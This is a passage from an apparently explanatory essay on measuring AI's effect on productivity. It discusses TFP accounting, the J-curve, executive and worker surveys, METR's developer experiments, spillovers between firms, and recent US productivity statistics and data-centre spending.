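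Some researchers calculate revenue-based TFP without subtracting purchases. They take the growth in sales per worker and remove only the part due to capital per worker. In all four rows capital and labour are constant, so their TFP figure would equal the first column and would leave out the cost of the subscription.

### Intangible capital and the J-curve

Firms also spend on AI in ways that no invoice records, such as the hours staff take to learn to use it and redesign their work. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, compares employees who redesign an organisation with employees who build it a new office. Both make something useful for years, but standard accounts record the office as output and the redesign as a cost that produced nothing.

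Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, work out how this affects measured TFP. Let N be the value of the intangible capital that firms create in a year, U the stock they have built up, R the income which that stock earns, and Y recorded output. As long as N is small compared with Y,

true TFP growth − measured TFP growth ≈ (N/Y) × growth of N − (R/Y) × growth of U

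The first term is the early error, which occurs while firms are producing more and more intangible capital. The statistics count the workers who make this capital but not the capital itself, so measured TFP growth is too low. The second term is the later error, which occurs when firms use the capital to produce ordinary goods. The statistics leave it out of the inputs, so its contribution is counted in TFP and measured growth is too high.

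Suppose that early on, firms create intangible capital worth 1% of output each year, and that amount grows by 50% a year. The small existing stock earns 0.5% of output and grows by 40% a year. The formula gives 0.5 − 0.2, so measured TFP growth is 0.3 percentage points too low. Years later, new intangible capital is worth 6% of output but grows by only 5% a year, while the stock also earns 6% of output and grows by 10% a year. The formula gives 0.3 − 0.6, so measured growth is 0.3 points too high.

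Heavy spending on intangible capital doesn't distort measured TFP growth much if it has been equally heavy for a long time, because the two errors roughly cancel once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate. A J-curve appears only when a new technology makes firms increase this kind of investment quickly.

For computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that correcting both errors would raise the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. If that gap had built up evenly over forty years, it would have grown by nearly 0.4 percentage points a year. An error of that size would hide all of Acemoglu's projected gain from AI and more than half of Aghion and Bunel's. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues inferred the missing investment indirectly, from the stock market, where investors valued companies with a lot of computer capital at far more than the equipment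 had cost. Investors may also have been paying for market power, or overpaying.

A small amount of unrecorded work could produce a similar error for AI. If every employee spent one hour of a 40-hour week learning to use AI and reorganising work around it, that would take 2.5% of labour, equivalent to about 1.75% of output if labour earns 70% of income. If firms built up to that level over three years and the hour produced something worth its cost, measured productivity growth would be too low by nearly 0.6 percentage points a year. If the hour produced nothing of lasting value, there would be no hidden output and the productivity loss would be real, like the one McElheran and colleagues think US factories suffered while they adjusted.

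#### Why aggregate data can't refute it

The J-curve is hard to test with national statistics because it is consistent with both slow and fast growth. If measured productivity stagnates while firms adopt AI, the economy may be in the dip. If it accelerates, the economy may be on the rise, and some of the acceleration may be spurious. The theory also doesn't predict when the dip will give way to the rise. Syverson writes that, for other technologies, the period of understatement could last well beyond a decade, and that it is too early to place AI on its curve with much precision.

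He concludes that even persistently slow growth would not show that AI has no effect. That is correct, but it also means that slow growth can't count as evidence for a hidden gain. The statistics leave out N and U, the two quantities that would decide the matter. Economists have to look for them inside firms, for example by measuring how many hours staff spend on training and redesign and checking whether firms that spent more hours later produce more. Babina, He and Jiang's work on organization capital is a step in that direction.

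### The survey of US finance executives

Baslandze and colleagues asked 734 US finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, how AI had affected their companies in 2025 and what effects they expected in 2026. Unusually, the survey covered sales, employment, capital and productivity separately, so the answers can be checked against one another.

Most of the answers came between 11 November and 8 December 2025, from a regular survey run by Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks. About 45% of its recently active members replied. According to the *Internet Appendix* by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), the median company had 118 employees and $46 million in sales. About 59% of the companies spent money on AI in 2025, and 85% expected to in 2026.

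The executives chose from bands such as "1 to 5%", which Baslandze and colleagues converted to midpoints. They then calculated the growth in labour productivity that the answers implied:

implied productivity growth = change in sales due to AI − change in employment due to AI

A company that credits AI with 3% more sales and no change in staff has an implied gain of 3% in output per worker. The executives also estimated this gain directly. Baslandze and colleagues used the growth-accounting equation to split the implied gain into capital deepening and revenue-based TFP. They set capital's share at 0.3 for most industries, 0.4 for manufacturing and construction, and 0.2 for services with fewer graduates.

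| Average effect of AI | 2025 | 2026, expected |
|---|---|---|
| Output per worker, as executives estimate it directly | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Sales per worker, implied by their other answers | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Part of the implied gain from capital deepening | 0.1 points | 0.3 points |
| Part of the implied gain from revenue-based TFP | 0.5 points | 1.5 points |

The averages don't show that at least three-quarters of companies had no implied gain in 2025 and at least half expect none in 2026. The paper gives "median" gains for 2026 of 1.6% at small companies and 2.4% at large ones, but these must be averages, because the appendix gives a median of zero for the whole sample.

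The 2025 average also depends on using the midpoint of each band. If every company with a gain was in the lowest band and gained 1% rather than the midpoint of 3%, the average would be 0.2% instead of 0.6%. Yotzov and colleagues, who also used bands, found an average gain of only 0.29% over three years. Both surveys therefore show small gains so far, but one estimate is about 0.1% a year and the other is 0.6%.

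#### Renting AI instead of buying it

Capital deepening accounts for only about 15% of the implied gain, whereas in the 1990s investment in computers and software contributed about as much to US labour productivity growth as TFP did. The difference arises mainly because most companies rent their AI. Subscriptions, services and training make up 65% of AI spending at small companies and 54% at those with at least 500 employees. In *AI, productivity, and work*, a column on the survey, Baslandze and colleagues describe this as renting intangible capital from the technology firms that build it.

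A second method, used to check the 15%, estimates capital growth from what companies spent on AI hardware and on developing their own systems. It gives 16% for 2025 and 24% for 2026. Both methods leave subscriptions out of capital, as the national accounts do. But the survey's revenue-based TFP doesn't subtract subscriptions as purchased inputs either, so the calculation omits their cost.

This omission hardly matters for a typical company today. The median small company expected to spend $357 per employee on AI of all kinds in 2026. A company with the median sales and median number of employees sells about $390,000 per employee, so the spending is about 0.1% of sales, and subtracting all of it would lower a TFP gain of 1.5% to about 1.4%. The omission will matter more if companies start to spend thousands of dollars per worker, as in the chair company example.

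Other purchased inputs are a bigger problem. Baslandze and colleagues find that gains are larger at companies that invest in AI to improve their products or to reach and serve customers. In 2025 each of these motives went with a gain about 0.8 points larger, and for 2026 with one about 1.1 or 1.2 points larger. Cutting costs other than labour had no such link, but the measure almost guarantees that result. When a company uses AI to waste less material, its sales per worker don't change, so a successful cost-cutter looks as if it gained nothing. (A footnote in the paper has this the wrong way round. It says that revenue-based TFP can exceed value-added TFP when AI cuts the cost of purchased inputs, but at constant sales such a cut raises value added only.)

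The customer-related gains may include higher prices and sales won from competitors. The 1.5% is therefore a poor guide to how much more efficient these companies expect to become, and it could be too high or too low.

### Why executives report more than their sales show

In both years, the executives' direct estimates are 1.2 points higher than the gains implied by their own sales and employment figures. Baslandze and colleagues think the main reason is that the benefits take time to reach sales. Staff already do some tasks faster, but they also spend time experimenting and learning, and some improvements in quality may not have raised sales yet. The researchers' evidence is that the direct estimate for 2025 closely matches the implied gain for 2026 in all four broad sectors, as it would if sales lagged by about a year.

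The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same executives gave both numbers in the same questionnaire. An executive who wrongly believes that AI made staff 2% more productive this year would expect sales to catch up next year. The appendix shows that these executives, like those in Yotzov and colleagues' surveys, usually forecast sales well. But companies can check sales forecasts against their sales records, while they have no record of what output would have been without AI.

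Experiments show that people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants expected AI to save them 55.7 seconds on simple tasks, but it saved 7.5. On the easiest versions, people took 10 seconds longer with AI, mainly because using a chatbot takes time.

The best-known case is an experiment that METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran in early 2025 (METR, 2026). Experienced software developers worked on their own open-source projects, and the tasks on which they could use AI were chosen at random. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

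An error like that would be more than enough to explain the executives' gap. If US employees overestimated AI's effect by 40 points during the 1.8 hours a week they report using it (4.5% of a 40-hour week), they would overestimate their total productivity by 1.8 points. An error of 27 points would produce the whole gap of 1.2 points.

The developers' error is probably smaller now because the tools have improved. METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025, covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, although neither result is statistically significant. The true savings are probably larger, since 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and some people refused to take part for the same reason. No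 later study appears to have compared perceived and measured savings for the same group, so the current size of the error is unknown.

#### Time, value and sales

People may also estimate the time they save correctly but be wrong to treat it as output. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. One reason is that AI makes minor jobs quick enough to be worth doing. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard and count the days it would otherwise have taken as time saved, though nobody would have built it without AI.

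Even the value figures look high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The sample is also unrepresentative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Saved time may not become output. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that workers who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working as a result, or 1.4% less when averaged across all workers. About half of the users saved almost nothing, while a small group reported savings of more than 20%. If people use the spare time to rest, they produce more per hour of actual work, but the company pays the same wages and sells the same amount. An executive who sees staff finishing early could reasonably report a productivity gain of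 1 or 2% even though sales have not risen.

Falling prices could have the same effect. If a company makes 1.8% more per worker and cuts its prices by 1.2%, its sales per worker rise only 0.6% in dollars. In that case, the executives' direct estimate would be the better measure of efficiency. Baslandze and colleagues did not ask how AI had affected prices, so they can't rule this out. It seems unlikely to explain much, though, because so few firms report large gains.

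Of these explanations, optimism and unused time have the most evidence. Delay is plausible for companies using AI to develop new products, but so far the only evidence for it is the executives' expectations. The 0.6% is therefore the safer estimate of what these companies gained in 2025, though it also reflects some optimism because the executives had to judge how much of their sales growth was due to AI. If Baslandze and colleagues are right about delay, the same executives should report at the end of 2026 that AI raised their sales per worker by about 1.8% that year.

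## How firm gains add up to an economy

Suppose that AI raises TFP by 4% at the firms that use it, that these firms produce 30% of the economy's value added, and that nothing changes at other firms. By Hulten's theorem, the economy's TFP rises by

0.30 × 4% = 1.2%

Spread over ten years, a 4% gain at adopters raises economy-wide productivity growth by about 0.12 percentage points a year, which is consistent with a forecast as low as the Congressional Budget Office's 0.1.

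The 30% is a share of value added, not of firms. About 20% of European firms use AI, but *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026) reports that 52% of large firms do, compared with 17% of small ones. Adopters therefore probably produce well over 20% of Europe's output.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate a 4% productivity gain for European firms that adopted AI, and they compare it with forecasts of about 0.7 points a year for the whole economy. Even if the 4% were a TFP gain, every firm in the economy would have to achieve it within six years to match those forecasts. The economy-wide gain rises as more firms adopt, but it can't exceed 4% unless the gain per firm grows.

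### The missing intercept

The 1.2% also depends on the assumption that AI changes nothing at firms that don't use it. Comparing adopters with other firms can't test this, because the comparison measures only how far adopters moved ahead. The economy's gain is

average gain = c + s × d

where d is the adopters' lead, s is their share of value added, and c is the change that AI causes at the other firms. With the numbers above, the average gain is c + 1.2%. If AI lowered productivity by 1.2% at the other firms, the economy would gain nothing, and researchers would still measure a lead of 4%.

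Economists call c the missing intercept, because in a regression the intercept is the part of the outcome that all firms share. Better controls, a good instrumental variable or a randomised trial don't recover c, since they only improve the estimate of d.

Suppose two hotels have the same sales and the same number of staff. Hotel A starts using AI and Hotel B does not.

| What happens | Sales per worker at A | Sales per worker at B | A's measured lead | Both hotels together |
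|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's staff serve more guests, and B is unaffected | +4% | 0 | 4% | +2% |
| A's AI advertising wins guests from B | +4% | −4% | 8% | 0 |
| B copies A's new methods without using AI | +4% | +3% | 1% | +3.5% |

In the row with the largest measured lead, A gains only what B loses, so the two hotels together gain nothing. Economists call this business stealing. In the last row, B benefits from A's AI (a spillover), and the measured lead is less than a third of the true average gain.

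A firm that wins sales from a rival may still have become more efficient. If AI makes Hotel A cheaper to run and A attracts Hotel B's guests by cutting prices, guests pay less and the hotels need fewer resources to serve them. If AI only improves A's advertising, the gain is limited to any benefit guests get from staying somewhere that suits them better.

#### Attempts to measure it

Some of the gain that Baslandze and colleagues found in their survey of US finance executives may have been taken from rivals, whose losses the survey doesn't cover. Acharya and colleagues allow for a fall at non-adopters in their 0.61% estimate, but only at those in their sample.

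*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a more direct test. It takes firms with little exposure to AI and estimates whether their productivity changes as rivals in the same industry and province become more exposed. A fall in productivity would suggest business stealing, and a rise would suggest spillovers. The paper checks its methods on simulated firms, where the true effect of AI is known, so it doesn't provide evidence about real firms. The test would also miss the effects of rivals in other provinces, which matter for firms that sell online.

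*The Innovation Tax* (2026), a study of US banks, uses formulas that separate the effect of a bank's own AI from the effect of AI at connected banks. If the weights on each bank's connections add up to one, its general formula gives a simple result for the case in which every bank adopts AI:

total effect = (β + θ) ÷ (1 − ρ)

Here β is the effect of a bank's own adoption, θ is the effect of average adoption at connected banks, and ρ measures how far a bank's productivity moves with theirs. Suppose β is 4%, θ is −3% and ρ is zero. A bank that adopts AI alone gains 4%, but if all banks adopt it, each gains 1%. The estimated gain depends on which banks the researcher treats as connected, and productivity at banks in the same area may move together for reasons unrelated to AI.

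There is some evidence of positive spillovers. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) estimates how a firm's sales vary with the number of AI specialists at other firms, holding constant its own capital, materials, AI specialists and other staff. This link is about a third as strong as the one with the firm's own AI specialists. It comes mainly from specialists at firms with flat hierarchies, perhaps because people there share knowledge more freely. But a boom in demand could produce the same pattern by raising sales and leading many firms to hire AI specialists at once.

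### A Danish test of effects on non-adopters

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) address the missing intercept for generative AI directly in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that AI could affect most, including software development, marketing and teaching. They linked the answers to monthly government records of pay and hours.

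From the launch of ChatGPT to December 2024, pay and hours changed by about the same amount for chatbot users as for similar non-users. Total hours also changed about as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbots as at those that didn't. The estimates rule out average effects above 2%.

Equal changes could hide an effect on everyone, so Humlum and Vestergaard looked for one in three ways. The 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of Danish working hours and earnings. Among workers who had never used a chatbot for work, 99.5% said that AI hadn't affected their earnings. Humlum and Vestergaard also built a model in which adopters affect other firms by producing more and so lowering prices in their industry. If a non-adopter's own output stays the same, then

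change in its price = (1/ε − 1/η) × rise in the industry's output

where ε measures how readily customers switch between firms in an industry, and η how readily they switch between industries. With ε at 4 and η at 1, a 1% rise in the industry's output lowers the non-adopter's price by 0.75%. Any measure based on sales would then show this firm as less productive, although it is as efficient as before. The industry would also have the same total sales while producing 1% more, so adding up firms' sales would miss a real gain.

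Humlum and Vestergaard found no change at adopters that could cause such effects, and they conclude that the missing intercept is close to zero. Their evidence is convincing for pay and jobs but much weaker for productivity. They couldn't measure productivity directly because their data on firms' finances ended in 2022. Their model instead infers extra output from workers' pay, assuming that employers compete for workers and pay them what they add to output. If workers received only a third of a 3% productivity gain, their pay would rise by 1%, which is too little for the study to detect.

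About 10% of teachers who didn't use AI chatbots reported that the chatbots created new work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use. This work is a burden on schools, but it doesn't show up in teachers' pay or recorded hours.

### When workers and capital move between firms

Aggregate TFP can rise without any firm improving if workers and capital move to more productive firms. Suppose firms that use AI produce 20% more than others from the same inputs and have 30% of the economy's workers and capital. If their share grows to 35%, average productivity rises by 0.9%. This calculation assumes that workers who move become as productive as their new colleagues. If AI-using firms are more productive partly because their workers are more skilled, the gain is smaller.

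Moving workers between firms can also lower TFP. Suppose a firm with little competition pays $40 for an additional hour of work that produces $60 worth of goods, while an hour at other firms produces $40 worth. If AI helps the dominant firm expand by 1,000 hours taken from the other firms, the economy's output rises by $20,000 with no extra inputs. If the firm instead uses AI to find customers who will pay more, raises its prices and sells less, workers move to the other firms and the economy loses at least $20 of output for each hour moved. The firm's own revenue-based TFP could rise in both cases. This is one reason to take Aghion and Bunel's worry about a few firms dominating AI seriously.

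Large US companies that had built AI deeply into their work were more profitable, but not clearly more productive. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026), which covers 2016 to 2025, finds that these companies were about 6% more profitable than non-adopters, while those in the early stages of using AI were 1 to 3% less profitable. AI use had no significant link with revenue per employee. The extra profit could come from lower costs, which would be a gain in efficiency, or from greater market power.

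The lack of a link with revenue per employee is weak evidence against a productivity gain. If a company's profit is 12% of its sales, a 6% rise in profit equals only about 0.7% of sales, which would be hard to detect among companies as varied as these.

In Denmark, employment had not yet shifted towards firms that adopted chatbots. More productive firms were somewhat more likely to encourage their use, but workplaces that did so had grown no faster by the end of 2024. The estimates rule out differences larger than 0.5% of employment in monthly hiring or departures.

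Some workers changed occupation. By December 2024, chatbot users had increased their hours in their current occupation by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users had. Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched occupation than for Danish workers in general. But people often switch for better pay, and the comparison group includes everyone who stayed in the same occupation, so AI may account for little of the difference.

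Reallocation can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI. Syverson (2026) notes that Americans started more businesses and changed jobs more often as the pandemic emergency eased, around the time US productivity growth accelerated.

### From faster tasks to a more productive firm

A firm's output can rise by much less than experiments on single tasks suggest, because tasks that AI doesn't speed up become bottlenecks. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, gives the example of a software developer who writes code twice as fast but still has to attend meetings and wait for colleagues to review the code.

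If a developer spends 12 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, doubling their coding speed saves 6 hours, or 15% of the week. Even writing code instantly would save only 30%, because the other 28 hours of work would remain, which is Baumol's effect on the scale of one team.

Speeding up one step of work can also slow the next. Imas reports that in the trials where developers with a coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, the share of their software builds that succeeded fell by 5.5 percentage points. Workday, a business software company, estimates that reviewing, correcting and verifying AI output takes up 37 to 40% of the time AI saves workers, according to Hazan. At that rate, the 6 hours a developer saves shrink to about 3.7, or 9% of the week.

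Other costs fall on people who never use the tool. The main example in *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) is an AI tool at Morgan Stanley that turns a client meeting into a summary, a draft email and updated records. Financial advisers used to spend 30 minutes on this and now spend seconds. But the bank also needs systems to supply the data, controls on the model's errors and specialists to oversee it. An estimate of the time advisers save leaves out these costs.

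A Swedish trial of AI for reading breast scans shows how a bottleneck can limit the gains from a successful tool. The trial used predictive AI and included about 106,000 women. Imas reports that AI cut the number of readings by radiologists by 44% and that doctors found 338 cancers with it, against 262 without it. Hospitals can't screen 44% more women as a result, because they would also need more scanners and more staff to take the images. The main gains are better diagnoses, which a count of women screened would not measure, and radiologists' time, which is valuable only if they have other patients to help.

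#### How much time workers save

People also use AI for only a small part of their work. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of US workers had used AI for their job in the previous week, but it assisted only 6.3% of all working hours, according to FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports quarterly results from a survey that asks US workers how many more hours they would have needed last week without generative AI. The answers for the same quarter implied that AI saved 2.2% of all working hours.

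These figures imply that AI saves about 26% of the time a task would otherwise take. For every 100 hours that Americans work, AI assists 6.3, and without AI that work would have taken 8.5 hours, so the saving is 2.2 ÷ 8.5. This is almost the same as the 27% that Acemoglu took from experiments. Workers' own reports therefore fit the experimental results, and the total time saved is small mainly because people use AI for so few hours.

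If every saved hour produced as much as an ordinary hour, and labour's share of income is 0.7, saving 2.2% of hours would raise TFP by about 1.5%. The saving was 1.4% in late 2024, so it has grown by about 0.5 points a year, which would add at most 0.35 points a year to TFP growth. That is half of Aghion and Bunel's forecast and more than three times the Congressional Budget Office's.

The growth in total hours saved seems to come almost entirely from new users. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* reports that people who used generative AI saved 5.4% of their hours in late 2024. In mid-2026, 39.2% of workers used it and savings across all workers were 2.2% of hours, or about 5.6% per user. If savings per user stay flat, the total will stop rising once everyone who wants to use AI does. But new users may save less than early users, which would hide some improvement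 among people with more practice.

Danish users reported smaller savings, averaging about 3% of their hours and ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. About 60% of the workers surveyed had used a chatbot for their job, so the average saving across all of them was about 1.8%. The 11 occupations surveyed account for a fifth of Danish working hours, so their savings alone came to about 0.4% of the country's hours. Other occupations presumably saved some time too, which is one reason the US figure for late 2024 is higher.

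#### What happens to the saved time

Most Danish workers who saved time with AI said they spent that time working. About 85% did other tasks, around 30% did more of the task that AI had sped up, and fewer than 10% took longer breaks or more leisure (people could give more than one answer).

The value of that extra work is less certain. In an interview quoted by the technology news site Futurism, Humlum asked, "Is the marginal task I'm shifting my work toward a productive task?" People usually do their most important work first, so the tasks they add when they have spare time are probably worth less than average. If an hour of added work is worth half as much as an ordinary hour, the US saving of 2.2% would produce a TFP gain of about 0.8% instead of 1.5%.

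Some of the added work exists only because of AI. About 17% of Danish chatbot users had taken on new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with about 8% where employers did nothing to promote them. Around 35% of the new AI-related tasks were checking AI's output or making sure its use followed the rules, and 26% were fitting AI into existing work. Checking is a running cost, but fitting AI into existing work may be an investment that pays off later, as the productivity J-curve assumes.

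Even useful extra output raises an economy's productivity only if people want it. Imas describes a study by Reimers and Waldfogel of book publishing from 2022 to 2025, when the number of new books tripled and their average quality fell, mainly because of new authors. An author who writes three books in the time one used to take is three times as productive by a count of books. But readers don't have three times as many hours to read, so some of the new books' sales replace sales of other authors' books. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that the wider choice could eventually raise readers' consumer surplus, the value they get from books beyond what they pay, by 25 to 50%. GDP includes what people spend on books but not this gain.

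## What national productivity statistics show so far

If AI is making whole economies more efficient, national statistics should eventually show it. Syverson calculates for the Economic Innovation Group that US labour productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. He starts in mid-2022 because output per hour jumped and then fell back during the pandemic, which he attributes mostly to measurement problems. The recent rate is still well below the nearly 3% a year of 1995–2004, when American firms were adopting computers and the internet.

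*Productivity and Costs* (2026), the December release from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that US labour productivity in nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Over the full year it grew by 2.4%, with output up 2.6% and hours up 0.2%. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, close to the average of 2.2% since 1947, so growth has returned to its normal rate after a slow decade.

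A month earlier, BLS had estimated growth in the same quarter at 3.6%. The annual figure was 2.1% in BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which used the preliminary data. The quarter's strength may not last. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) notes that the biggest change from the previous quarter was in inventories, the goods firms had made but not yet sold.

### Why AI probably didn't start the pickup

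Productivity began to grow faster about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and about two years before spending on data centres took off. Syverson therefore doubts that AI alone started the pickup. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve conclude that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

AI could still be driving the faster productivity growth now, even though something else started it. Syverson thinks this becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts. Carollo and colleagues see only small effects so far but expect large and persistent ones eventually, because adoption is spreading and the models are improving quickly.

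Brynjolfsson, Syverson's co-author on the J-curve, is more optimistic about the present. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports Brynjolfsson's view that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy is entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve. Data from the next two quarters didn't support this view, as business-sector labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 0.08% in the first quarter of 2026 and 1.2% in the second, before the jump in the third.

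### Slower growth in hours

Output per hour rises faster when output grows faster or hours grow more slowly. In the United States, the cause was mainly slower growth in hours, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Compared with 2013–19, growth in labour input slowed by about 1.3 percentage points a year through 2025, while output growth barely changed.

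The growth-accounting equation shows how much difference this can make. Suppose output and capital both grow by 2.5% a year, hours grow by 1.5%, and capital's share of income is 0.3. TFP growth is then

2.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 1.5 = 0.7% a year

If growth in hours slows to 0.2% and nothing else changes, TFP growth becomes

2.5 − 0.3 × 2.5 − 0.7 × 0.2 = 1.6% a year

Labour productivity growth rises from 1.0% to 2.3% and TFP growth rises by 0.9 percentage points, although output grows no faster than before. Luck calculates that the slowdown in labour growth is large enough to explain the whole rise in measured TFP growth.

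The arithmetic doesn't identify a cause, since firms that used AI to do the same work with fewer people would produce the same figures. Luck thinks the cause was labour hoarding. A warehouse that needs 90 workers might have kept 100 through 2020 and 2021 because it expected demand to recover. When it lets the extra ten go, output per worker rises by 11% without any new technology.

He supports this by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus workers later slowed their growth in hours the most. He also tried six measures of an industry's exposure to AI, including one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries held back on labour after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth through 2024.

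These results are good evidence that AI had not raised productivity across whole industries by 2024, but the detailed industry data end that year, before much of the growth in AI use. Labour hoarding also becomes a weaker explanation for productivity growth over time, because a firm can shed its surplus workers only once, and output per hour is still growing by more than 2% a year nearly five years after the end of 2021.

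Some of the apparent shortfall in hours worked may be a counting error. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* explains that BLS corrects its employment figures with state unemployment insurance records, which omit unauthorised immigrants. If the number of omitted workers grew by 0.3% of the workforce in a year, BLS would overstate that year's productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

### Utilization-adjusted TFP

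TFP can also rise simply because people and machines are busier. Suppose a bakery runs its ovens six hours a day and its bakers spend part of their shift waiting. When orders increase, it runs the ovens nine hours a day and the bakers stop waiting. The bakery has the same ovens and pays its bakers for the same hours, so a TFP calculation would count the extra bread as a gain in efficiency.

Utilization-adjusted TFP is meant to remove this effect. Nobody measures effort across an economy, so economists infer it, mostly from changes in hours per worker, because they assume that firms lengthen the working week when they also ask for more effort. The best-known series is the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Total Factor Productivity*.

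In that series, adjusted TFP grew by 0.07% over the four quarters to early 2026, according to Luck, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. The 0.07% happens to match Acemoglu's projection for AI, but it includes growth from all causes. In the bank's August 2026 update, which covers the four quarters ending one quarter later, adjusted TFP fell by 0.42%.

| Growth at an annual rate, US business | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | Four-quarter average |
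|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | 4.55% | 2.33% | 0.08% | 1.20% | 2.04% |
| TFP | 3.52% | 1.02% | 0.18% | −0.34% | 1.10% |
| Utilization | 1.16% | 0.72% | 2.32% | 1.85% | 1.51% |
| Utilization-adjusted TFP | 2.35% | 0.30% | −2.13% | −2.19% | −0.42% |

The drop from 0.07% to −0.42% could have happened without any revision of old data, because the update adds a quarter in which adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of 2.19%. American firms' efficiency is very unlikely to have fallen that fast in early 2026. More likely, the method overstated how much harder people were working, or the statistics understated output, as they would if firms were building unrecorded intangible capital at the start of a J-curve.

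Business-sector labour productivity grew 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, according to Li (2026), *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, published by the San Francisco Fed. Capital investment and higher utilization contributed 1.3 percentage points of that growth, nearly twice as much as in 2005–22. Adjusted TFP contributed 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 in 2005–22 and about 2 in 1996–2004.

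Labour productivity grew about 1 percentage point faster than in 2005–22, and only 0.2 points of that came from adjusted TFP. If AI caused all of the 0.2, its contribution would be three times Acemoglu's annual estimate and less than a third of Aghion and Bunel's. Slow growth in hours probably explains some of the rest, because capital per hour rises faster when hours grow slowly.

A productivity boom could have just begun even if TFP growth is still low. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the model puts the probability that the United States is in a fast period at 57% based on labour productivity and 21% based on adjusted TFP.

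The bank also describes a similar gap in the 1990s, when labour productivity pulled ahead of TFP from about mid-1996. With data only up to 1997, the model's results would have been inconclusive, although a boom was already under way. But this is one precedent, and an investment boom that never makes firms more efficient would also push labour productivity ahead of TFP.

### Industries that use AI more

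If AI is behind the pickup, productivity should have accelerated most in the industries that use it most. Syverson tests this by calculating each sector's contribution to national productivity growth, which is its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of hours worked. A sector with 10% of all hours and growth of 3% a year contributes 0.3 percentage points. He then compares the change in each sector's contribution from 2007–19 to 2019–25 with the share of its firms using AI in 2025, weighted by employment.

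Sectors that use more AI had a larger productivity pickup, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance. National statistics divide the economy into only about 20 sectors, and with 19 sectors a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

Few retailers use AI, yet retail productivity accelerated sharply. Without retail, the correlation between AI use and productivity acceleration is more than twice as large and much less likely to be due to chance. Syverson admits that dropping retail puts him on "thin statistical ice", and he is right, because removing the point that fits worst will strengthen almost any pattern. Retailers may have become more productive for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the move to online shopping, but such factors also affected other sectors, including some that use a lot of AI.

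Li avoids the pandemic by comparing 2024–25 with 2006–19 in the four sectors with the highest adoption: professional services, information, finance and education. Professional services increased its contribution more than any other industry, but the other three did not contribute more than before. Luck also found no link, using six measures of exposure, so Syverson's weak positive result is the most favourable of the three.

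### The data-centre boom

AI companies' spending on data centres affects productivity statistics however well people use AI. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, reports that combined capital spending by Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will probably exceed $800 billion in 2026, twice the 2025 figure. He expects the buildout to average 3.6% of US GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railway or telecommunications booms reached.

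Data centres can raise labour productivity without any gain in efficiency. Building them increases demand, which keeps people and equipment busier. Once they open, they add to capital, and because they employ few people, the computing they sell raises the country's output per hour. A TFP calculation subtracts the servers' contribution, and the utilization adjustment should remove the effect of demand. The remainder would include efficiency gains among AI users, such as an insurer that handles more claims with the same staff, computers and purchased services.

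Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates the AI boom's effect on demand in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026). He uses the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy to compare the actual economy with one in which data-centre spending had stayed on its 2015–22 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count towards GDP. The buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3%. Adding the stock market boom, which makes shareholders richer and more willing to spend, brings the total to 0.6%.

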